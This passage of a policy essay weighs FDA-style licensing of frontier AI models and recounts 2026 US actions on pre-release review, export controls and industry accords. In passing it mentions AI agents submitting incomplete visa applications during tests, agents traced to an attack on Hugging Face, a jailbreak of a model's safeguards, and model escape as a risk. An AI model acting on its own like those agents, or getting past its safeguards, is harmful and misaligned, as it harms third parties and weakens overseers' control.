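American drug companies already had to submit evidence of safety before 1962, so Peltzman compared a strict system of drug review with a milder one. His study doesn't show what the milder system cost.

Grabowski and his colleagues found no statistically significant drop in the productivity of drug research when Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, though with only 11 years of data they could have missed a moderate one. British productivity then fell by more than half between 1966–70 and 1970–74, around the time Britain began to require proof of effectiveness. This evidence is a good argument against making developers prove that a model is useful, or letting a regulator take as long as it likes, but a weaker argument against a check for a few severe hazards with a fixed deadline.

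The AI Now Institute wants regulators to examine both whether AI systems are safe and whether they work, because nobody can weigh risks against benefits without evidence of the benefits. That is reasonable for an AI product that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test, and requiring evidence that it works would add what was probably the most expensive part of drug regulation.

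Peltzman's estimate of the law's benefits also applies poorly to frontier models. He measured the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. Patients can eventually notice that a drug is useless and stop buying it, so the market corrects some of these mistakes without a regulator. Outsiders harmed by a misused model have no such protection. Studies like Peltzman's can therefore help predict the drawbacks of licensing, but they are little help in estimating how much harm to outsiders it would prevent.

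### Delay across the whole economy

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a sequel to Thierer and Chilson's 2023 article, argues that holding back a frontier model could do more harm than holding back a drug. A drug treats one disease, whereas a model might help doctors read scans, companies find security flaws and scientists discover drugs. The essay adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models are released and superseded within 10 to 15 months.

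However, people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the previous one. Suppose the value of the best available model doubles every year, and licensing delays every model by three months. The public would then always have the best model from three months earlier, with about 84% of the value of the newest one. If the value doubled every two years, the figure would be about 92%. A loss of 8 to 16% across much of the economy would be very large, but people would still benefit from progress.

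Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what the license prevents. If the delay cost $20 billion a year, a license meant to prevent a $2 trillion catastrophe would have to reduce the yearly chance of that catastrophe by at least one percentage point to justify the loss. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. A legislature can still reduce the cost by keeping the phases short and exempting models that pose no new hazard.

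The essay's main drug example somewhat overstates how long the FDA delayed patients' access. It says the agency approved propranolol, a beta-blocker, in 1968, three years after European patients got it, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. But in the meantime, American doctors could lawfully use their own judgment to prescribe it for those conditions. By contrast, *Certified Safe* would ban off-label deployment of AI, so a narrow approval could block useful work.

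### Large developers and their challengers

Large companies can pay lawyers and compliance teams and survive a delayed release, but *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. Drug markets provide some evidence that strict approval rules limit competition. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after regulators made it easier in 2017 to produce generic drugs, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Easier entry also discouraged innovation, but the gain to consumers was larger.

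The AI Now Institute is much more supportive of FDA-style rules, but it calls the FDA "a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition between firms". It also notes that Microsoft lobbied for licensing, and asks whether licensing would favor established companies. The support of Microsoft and OpenAI suggests that they expected to manage the burden, though it doesn't prove that licensing would protect them.

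A compute threshold would protect most small developers. If a license application costs $5 million, it adds 50% to the cost of a $10 million training run but only 5% to a $100 million run. A threshold set near the compute used in the larger run would exempt the smaller developer.

The threshold helps a startup less if it is trying to catch the leaders. Suppose it spends $20 million a month and has one nearly finished model. A three-month wait would cost it $60 million before it earned anything, while a large competitor could keep selling its last licensed model. Companies the regulator already knows might also get faster approvals, as Carpenter's model of drug review predicts. The regulator could offset some of this by scaling its fees to revenue and reviewing first-time applicants promptly. It shouldn't accept weaker safety evidence from them, because a startup's model can be just as dangerous.

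University laboratories would mostly fall below the threshold too, unless the law also covered people who modify large models, as the 2025 Senate bill does. Licensing would be harder for open-weight developers, whatever their size. A regulator should ask for stronger evidence before a release that nobody can reverse, so it would probably refuse some open-weight models that it would approve as closed services. Researchers and small companies that depend on free models would lose access to the refused ones. Lower fees wouldn't prevent this, because the refusals would result from the stricter evidence requirement.

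### Capture by the firms it licenses

A captured regulator puts the interests of the firms it oversees ahead of the public's. The AI Now Institute considers the movement of staff between the FDA and drug companies a lasting problem. It also objects to the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, because the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies, which gives them leverage over it.

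That leverage could be greater in AI because there are fewer frontier developers than drug companies. If five developers paid 80% of the reviewers' salaries in equal shares, each would pay 16%. An agency that relied so heavily on each developer might hesitate to refuse a model if the refusal could bankrupt its developer or cause it to move abroad.

Congress could instead set a compulsory levy without negotiating it with developers, or pay for the agency from general taxes. Tax funding would remove the developers' leverage but leave the agency exposed to budget cuts, perhaps after it refused to license a popular model. A levy that was written into law and didn't depend on the number of approvals seems better.

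The agency's staff would be hard to separate from the industry, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to. A long ban on moving to a regulated company would make officials more independent but would also discourage many good candidates from joining the agency. A shorter ban, covering only companies whose models the official had reviewed, might be a workable compromise.

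Without licensing, developers decide for themselves whether to release a model, so licensing by a captured regulator would often be no worse at stopping dangerous releases than no licensing. But it could still do harm if customers trusted a model because the government had approved it, or if established developers persuaded the regulator to delay their competitors.

### Political use of the veto

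In a 2026 article, the Cato Institute warns that officials who could refuse to license models would probably use that power to punish companies they disliked. It argues that the FDA could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and that the temptation would be stronger with a product that writes and speaks. A refusal could cost a developer billions of dollars, so even a hint of one might lead the developer to change what its model says about the president.

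The same article weakens the case against formal licensing. In 2026 the White House used export controls to restrict some of Anthropic's models, even though its review process was officially voluntary. Cato opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that such a system has legal limits. The FDA must decide on technical grounds, and a review system created by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. If a president has other ways to pressure developers, a licensing law may make the president easier to challenge in court.

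Protection against politically motivated refusals depends on how the law is written. Under the 2024 Senate bill, a developer would appeal to the same administration that had refused its model. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act would choose officials at random and let developers appeal to the courts, which would make it considerably harder for a president to arrange a refusal.

A regulator can't publish its proof that a model helps people make pathogens, so outsiders would still find it hard to tell a real danger from an excuse to refuse a license. Judges with security clearance could examine the evidence in private on appeal. But if officials approved a political ally's dangerous model, the developer would have no reason to appeal, so the law should require written reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

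A company-wide license would be especially useful to a vindictive official, who could threaten every product the company sells, whereas refusing to license one model would leave the company's other models on the market.

### Licensing and free speech

Will Duffield complained that the 2024 model act would create a system of prior restraint. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same argument about any FDA-style approval requirement. It says the First Amendment gives AI some protection because it is an information technology.

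The strength of this objection depends on what the regulator judges. Officials who refused a model because of its political opinions would be censoring speech, but refusing one because it could break into hospital computers by itself would be closer to regulating a dangerous machine. Refusing a model because it could give instructions for making a pathogen falls in between, since the dangerous product is text. Developers of open-weight models could also argue that releasing weights is a form of publication.

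The FDA's burden of proof, which falls on the applicant, might cause particular trouble in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's procedure for licensing films. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that the First Amendment does not protect a film, and that a court must be able to review the decision quickly. If judges treated the release of a model in the same way, a law that made the developer prove its model safe would be hard to defend.

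The AI Now Institute suggests the law could control sales instead of marketing, partly to avoid this kind of challenge. That might work for a paid chatbot but would not cover a developer that gives its model's weights away. A law limited to a few dangerous abilities, with a short deadline and a quick appeal to a court, would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that let officials judge whether a model was safe in general.

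### Staff and money

A frontier AI regulator could be much smaller than the FDA because it would review fewer products. The table gives a rough estimate, based on assumed workloads, for a regulator that checks only listed hazards.

| Work | Assumed load | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of new models | 20 a year, with 10 people for three months each | 50 |
| Reviews of major updates | 40 a year, with 3 people for one month each | 10 |
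| Inspectors | 8 for each of five developers | 40 |
| Design and maintenance of tests | A permanent team | 50 |
| Law, security and administration | A permanent team | 50 |
| Total | | 200 |

If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the staff would cost $80 million a year, excluding computing power for tests. That is less than a tenth of the drug fees the FDA collected in 2018. Five developers splitting the bill equally would each pay $16 million, a modest sum for a company whose training runs cost more than $100 million. The FAA employs about seven times as many people to certify aircraft.

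A regulator would probably find it harder to hire the 60 reviewers than to fund their jobs. It would compete with developers for the same specialists, and normal government salaries may not be enough to attract them. If it filled only 30 of the jobs, it could finish only half of each year's applications, and the backlog would grow. Developers would then blame the law for delays caused mostly by unfilled jobs.

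Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, enough for 25 people at the cost assumed here. Neither institute was set up to license models, and a law giving either one that job would have to fund reviewers before the first applications arrived. Congress didn't authorize drug review fees until 30 years after the 1962 law, and patients spent much of that time waiting for an understaffed agency.

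## What happened when Washington tried pre-release review in 2026?

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era rule that made AI developers submit safety tests to the government. In June 2026, without a licensing law from Congress, his administration used export controls to effectively force one developer to withdraw its newest models. It also asked another to limit a launch to customers that officials had approved, and the developer agreed.

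### From Mythos to a canceled signing

The change began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but didn't release to the public. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that the company considered the threat to cybersecurity too great. On May 5 CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the center deleted the details from its website within days.

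The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an executive order on new models. He said models that might create security vulnerabilities should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would have kept such models off the market until their developers proved them safe. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the comment inside the administration.

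The draft order that leaked later that month instead set out a voluntary process, which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would lead classified tests to set the threshold for covered models. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this was about as modest as a federal order could be, but they accepted that 90 days was a real burden. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff for the reviews, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

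Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Görgen, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory.

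Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that even if the order was canceled, officials would still get access to models through private arrangements and would set the terms case by case. Both predictions fit what happened in June, although by then Trump had signed an order after all.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The signed order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

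The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability alone, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials. A developer has to ask whether it is covered, whereas under the Senate bills it could work this out by counting computation.

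The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no length for this limited release. The stated purpose of the limited release is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which is also the best argument for using a delay to prepare. The order doesn't specify which agency examines the model during the 30 days.

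The order sets no pass mark, does not require developers to delay a release after a bad result, and gives the government no power to forbid one. Under section 3(c), nothing in the review section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies no penalty for developers that stay out, but warns that they may do worse in competing for government contracts or for a place among the trusted partners.

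Section 3(c) states only that the review process does not create a licensing power. It doesn't remove powers that officials already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### Export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against uses such as hacking, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to far fewer customers.

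On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports its contents from a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a license from the Commerce Department. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws that let the government restrict exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

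Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export. The letter therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which had the same effect as a recall. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

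Lutnick's letter gave no reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in a demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell which side was right.

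Anthropic also said that it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. If so, this cooperation didn't protect it after the launch. The company nevertheless wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

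Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. The department later lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The Cato Institute reports that Fable 5 came back with new safeguards, which limited its abilities and sent more requests to weaker models. The talks probably changed the product, but the public never learned what the government had required.

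*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) adds that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The timing doesn't show that the earlier dispute caused the later one, but suspicions of retaliation are hard to dismiss when officials won't explain a decision.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Fable 5 was still offline on June 26, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models as a limited preview. The government had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at about 20 companies. OpenAI sent names to the government, and officials responded (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

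The request followed concerns from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. DW attributes the concern to the models' skill at finding software flaws.

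OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, and there is no public sign of a legal order like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI had been briefing the government on the model for a month. By OpenAI's measure, Sol hadn't reached the critical level for hacking, because it found flaws in web browsers but didn't turn them into a complete working attack by itself. The company accepted the limited launch as the fastest route to a general release but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

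The preview came closer to a trial phase than anything else the government arranged that year. A small group got access first, OpenAI planned to add more companies the next week, and the public came last. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether customers could still do ordinary work. Those would be reasonable endpoints, but OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement what result would have stopped the rollout.

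CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given its approval (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began. That is less than half of the 30-day review in Osprey's shorter timeline, though the 13 days don't include the month of briefings.

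### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argues in *What Should Be Done* that the June order created an involuntary approval system despite its wording. The post appeared in the newsletter Hyperdimensional with a disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views.

Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Officials had no standard for deciding when a model as capable as Mythos was safe enough, so he expected them to keep refusing until they had one. He doubted they could write a good one soon. The administration had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the center's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

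Ball also argued that even a week's delay is expensive, because developers recover a large share of their training costs in the few months before competitors catch up. He added that developers need experience with large numbers of real users to improve their safeguards, and a preview for a few companies can't provide that.

Ball was wrong to expect refusal every time, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had both reached the public by early July. His complaint about unknown requirements was better founded, because neither release came with a published standard and the next developer had little more to go on than Anthropic or OpenAI had.

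Others made similar criticisms. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". The Cato Institute predicted that companies which refused the voluntary tests would probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case is weak evidence of retaliation, because Anthropic says it took part in testing. It better supports the worry that officials can force a model off the market even if its developer has cooperated.

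The administration rejected the charge. "No such permission is required or granted," a White House official told Axios about GPT-5.6, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official also said the June order bars mandatory licensing.

That answer is formally correct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI agreed to the request. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take its competitor's best models offline, so it may not have felt free to refuse. The answer doesn't hold for Fable 5, because Lutnick's letter explicitly required a license and his department decided when Anthropic no longer needed one.

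GPT-5.6's release can therefore plausibly be described as "de facto licensing", a formally voluntary process that developers can't in practice refuse. The Fable 5 controls formally required licenses for foreign access, but had the effect of a general ban. Both interventions were limited to cybersecurity and lasted only weeks.

Meanwhile, the government was working on a more permanent voluntary framework. On July 29, shortly before the order's 60-day deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that a final version was close. It was still unclear exactly how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether developers could really decline. Even a finished framework wouldn't have answered Ball fully, because the June order keeps the benchmarking process classified. Officials may share their assessments with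 developers, but a company planning its next model can't look up the threshold.

### The accord and the task force

In September the White House turned to the companies' own controls. On the 29th, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement.

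The one-page document calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks repairs, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable federal requirement. At the White House that day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

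The accord may still acquire some legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a slower route: voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. After an accident, for example, a victim's lawyer might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its largest competitors did.

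The accord most resembles the Blumenthal–Hawley framework without the license. It covers how a company manages its risks, and no official has to make a decision about a particular model before its release.

Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. Arnold & Porter points out that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on companies. The order did give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted that definition and later based a licensing law on it, the wording could determine which systems need a license.

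On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said on October 12 that companies must test their products before release and that the government wouldn't simply take their word for the results. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

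Clayton was more specific about what happens after release. On October 17 he discussed mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His example was that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. Carpenter and Ezell would start with roughly this kind of duty.

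The force held its first meeting in October and set up committees on incident reports, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* adds that a separate council of science advisers will study the risks of AI. Sacks, whose objections helped stop the May draft, leads that council.

On December 3, administration officials and the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by December 31 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and the companies are to announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

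Anthropic and OpenAI released new models without waiting for the auditors. By November 19, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*.

### Compared with drug approval

The table compares these arrangements with the FDA's on five points.

| | Drug approval | June order and GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 export controls | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
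| Statute | Written for drugs | None; an executive order and a request | Export laws written for other purposes | None |
| Published standards | Safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness | Classified threshold; no pass mark | None | Companies' internal standards, due January 2027 |
| Burden of proof | On the sponsor | Not assigned; OpenAI supplied evidence and experts | On Anthropic, without stated grounds | Not assigned |
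| Power to refuse | Yes, before sale | None in the order | Yes, over foreign access | None |
| Appeal | Within the agency and in court | No enforceable rights under the order | No published process; private talks | No official decision to appeal |

The lack of a statute explains much of the rest. Congress created the FDA, and Görgen stresses that the agency takes public comment on its rules, publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court by companies. He objected to the May draft largely because it gave the testing to the NSA, which works in secret by default. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, which suggests that civilian officials kept more of the testing than he expected, but the NSA still sets the threshold.

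Lutnick relied on a statute that wasn't designed for judging the safety of AI models. Export controls can keep technology from a foreign military, but the letter would have let Anthropic keep serving any American citizen, including a criminal who wanted to attack a hospital. Such a criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't be sure of excluding foreigners unless it cut off everyone.

Without published standards, the review also loses the benefit that Henry and Ottaviani found in committing to a standard early. Security is a good reason to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could teach people how to attack systems, but it is a weaker reason to hide which kinds of ability the review considers and who decides.

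The burden of proof in the OpenAI case was closer to Hassett's "proven safe" standard than the order required, because the company brought its evidence to officials and waited. Anthropic had to answer an accusation that nobody had put in writing, whereas the FDA has to give its reasons for a clinical hold in writing.

The government's strongest action came after release. Fable 5 already had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, and the businesses among them had to find a replacement without notice. An approval gate is supposed to find such problems earlier. The same letter would have had little effect on an open-weight model.

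The drug company Regenxbio sued over its clinical hold, but Anthropic negotiated and had its models back in less than three weeks, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have restored them. But Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion, and its staff could get a meeting at the Commerce Department on the next working day. A startup with a single model might not get that meeting, and it would have no formal procedure to use instead.

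## Do aviation, securities and nuclear regulation offer better models?

Most of the detailed plans published in 2026 copy regulators other than the FDA. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an agency like the FAA. In July Demis Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates securities brokers under government oversight. A paper from November treats AI like nuclear material and deadly pathogens, and some states favor independent auditors. All these plans avoid the long delays of drug trials. Most also leave out the FDA's main power, because they would let a developer release a model without prior approval.

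### Aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He bases his proposal mainly on the FAA. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

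For several years Amodei had mostly supported disclosure laws, because he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good requirements. He had learned from Anthropic's voluntary policies that a fixed list of requirements can miss some of the largest risks while 95% of the work goes to items that hardly matter. That is a good reason to keep the list short.

An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. The framework proposed by Anthropic (2026) includes no such certification for AI models. A developer would publish its test results when it released a model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would regularly review the risk reports, but the framework doesn't require a favorable review before a release.

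The framework gives legislators several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could act if a developer skipped its reports, chose an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator concluded that the developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for these remedies and forbid it from relying on its own view of the risk.

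By November, Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The department would have to show a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

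Anthropic's bill would reverse the burden of proof in drug law, which let Frances Kelsey hold back thalidomide without proof that it harmed fetuses. Gaps in the evidence would usually help the developer. The benefit is that developers would get strong protection from political pressure. The bill would probably have stopped the Commerce Department from taking Fable 5 offline with an unexplained letter two days after Amodei's essay appeared.

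Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The draft bill makes the opposite worry more plausible, that the company has written rules that would rarely stop it. The bill is an early, private draft with unclear prospects. Democrats will control the new Congress but not the White House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain.

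### Securities

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body with enough money, mostly from the AI industry, to hire first-rate staff and run large-scale tests. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

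A mandatory version would meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, which Anthropic's bill does not. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. In TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, says that comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that a voluntary outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The mandatory step may also be politically difficult. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

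The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months and eventually keep some of them secret from developers. This would make it harder to train a model to pass them. But a developer whose training run lasted four months could face tests that didn't exist when the run started. Henry and Ottaviani's argument for committing early suggests a compromise where the body keeps the tested hazards and passing standards fixed for a year or more and changes only the questions.

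The body Hassabis proposes could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasizes. The FDA has no such power, since it judges one company's drug at a time. An agreement among competitors to slow down could raise antitrust problems, which Hassabis doesn't discuss.

### Nuclear material and pathogens

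*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a short, unsigned policy outline, not a bill. It proposes that federal agencies for standards, security and health, together with the national laboratories, publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The Energy Department already sorts nuclear hazards by level, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories.

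A team of federal examiners would work inside each leading developer, as examiners do at major banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and review safeguards while a model was still in development. This arrangement suits dangers that arise before release. For example, a resident examiner might have traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents sooner than OpenAI did.

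But biosafety levels cover how laboratories contain pathogens, without setting conditions for releasing them to the public. The outline likewise gives examiners no explicit power to refuse a release. It clearly requires independent tests before deployment only for high-risk military and intelligence systems.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), fills part of this gap. ARI also wants permanent government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. They would hold developers to binding federal standards, including for models that only the developer's staff use. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or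 imminent severe harm.

### Independent auditors

Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its own safety plan and judging whether the plan is good enough, and it would never leave that judgment to private firms. A developer that followed a weak plan would pass a compliance-only audit every year. A year is also a long time between audits in this industry, given that Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026.

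California officials have suggested a stronger system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state report from November recommends that licensed verifiers turn state standards into tests, assess models continually and send regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could immediately halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The legislature would have to approve the plan first.

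Auditors can go easy on the companies that pay them. Lorica points to the credit rating agencies, which took money from banks before the 2008 financial crisis and gave top ratings to many of their shaky securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has independent standards and a long tradition of testing how products fail.

The way auditors are chosen could matter as much as who pays them. Suppose five accredited auditors miss a serious flaw 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the time. A developer that wants an easy audit would pick the worst one, and half of the flaws would get through. If the regulator assigned an auditor at random, an average of 30% would. Under ARI's eventual plan, the developer would choose one auditor and the government would assign another. If the government chose randomly from the other four, and the two auditors' mistakes were independent, 12.5%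 of flaws would get past both.

There are currently too few qualified auditors for any of these schemes. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that OpenAI's June blueprint depends on assessors and definitions that mostly don't exist yet. OpenAI's evaluator couldn't block a release either.

The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who could stop a model | Evidence | Length of review | Phases for models |
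|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Developer's tests and outside evaluators' reviews | No wait before release | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody at first; later the body itself | The body's tests, some of them secret | Up to 30 days | None |
| November hazard-level outline | No explicit power over civilian releases | Examiners' checks against the hazard level | Continuous | None, but safeguards increase with the hazard |
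| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Government examination against federal standards | Continuous | None |
| Illinois audits | Not part of the audit | Compliance with the developer's plan | Yearly | None |
| California report | State officials, subject to a court | Licensed verifiers' assessments | Continuous | None |

### Models with many uses

The FAA's approach doesn't help a regulator judge a general-purpose model. An airplane has one purpose, so the FAA can specify how steeply it must climb. Semafor's *View* argues that there is little hope of truly certifying an AI model as "safe" when every industry uses it. Nuclear regulation is a better comparison here because enriched uranium is dangerous whatever its owner plans to do with it.

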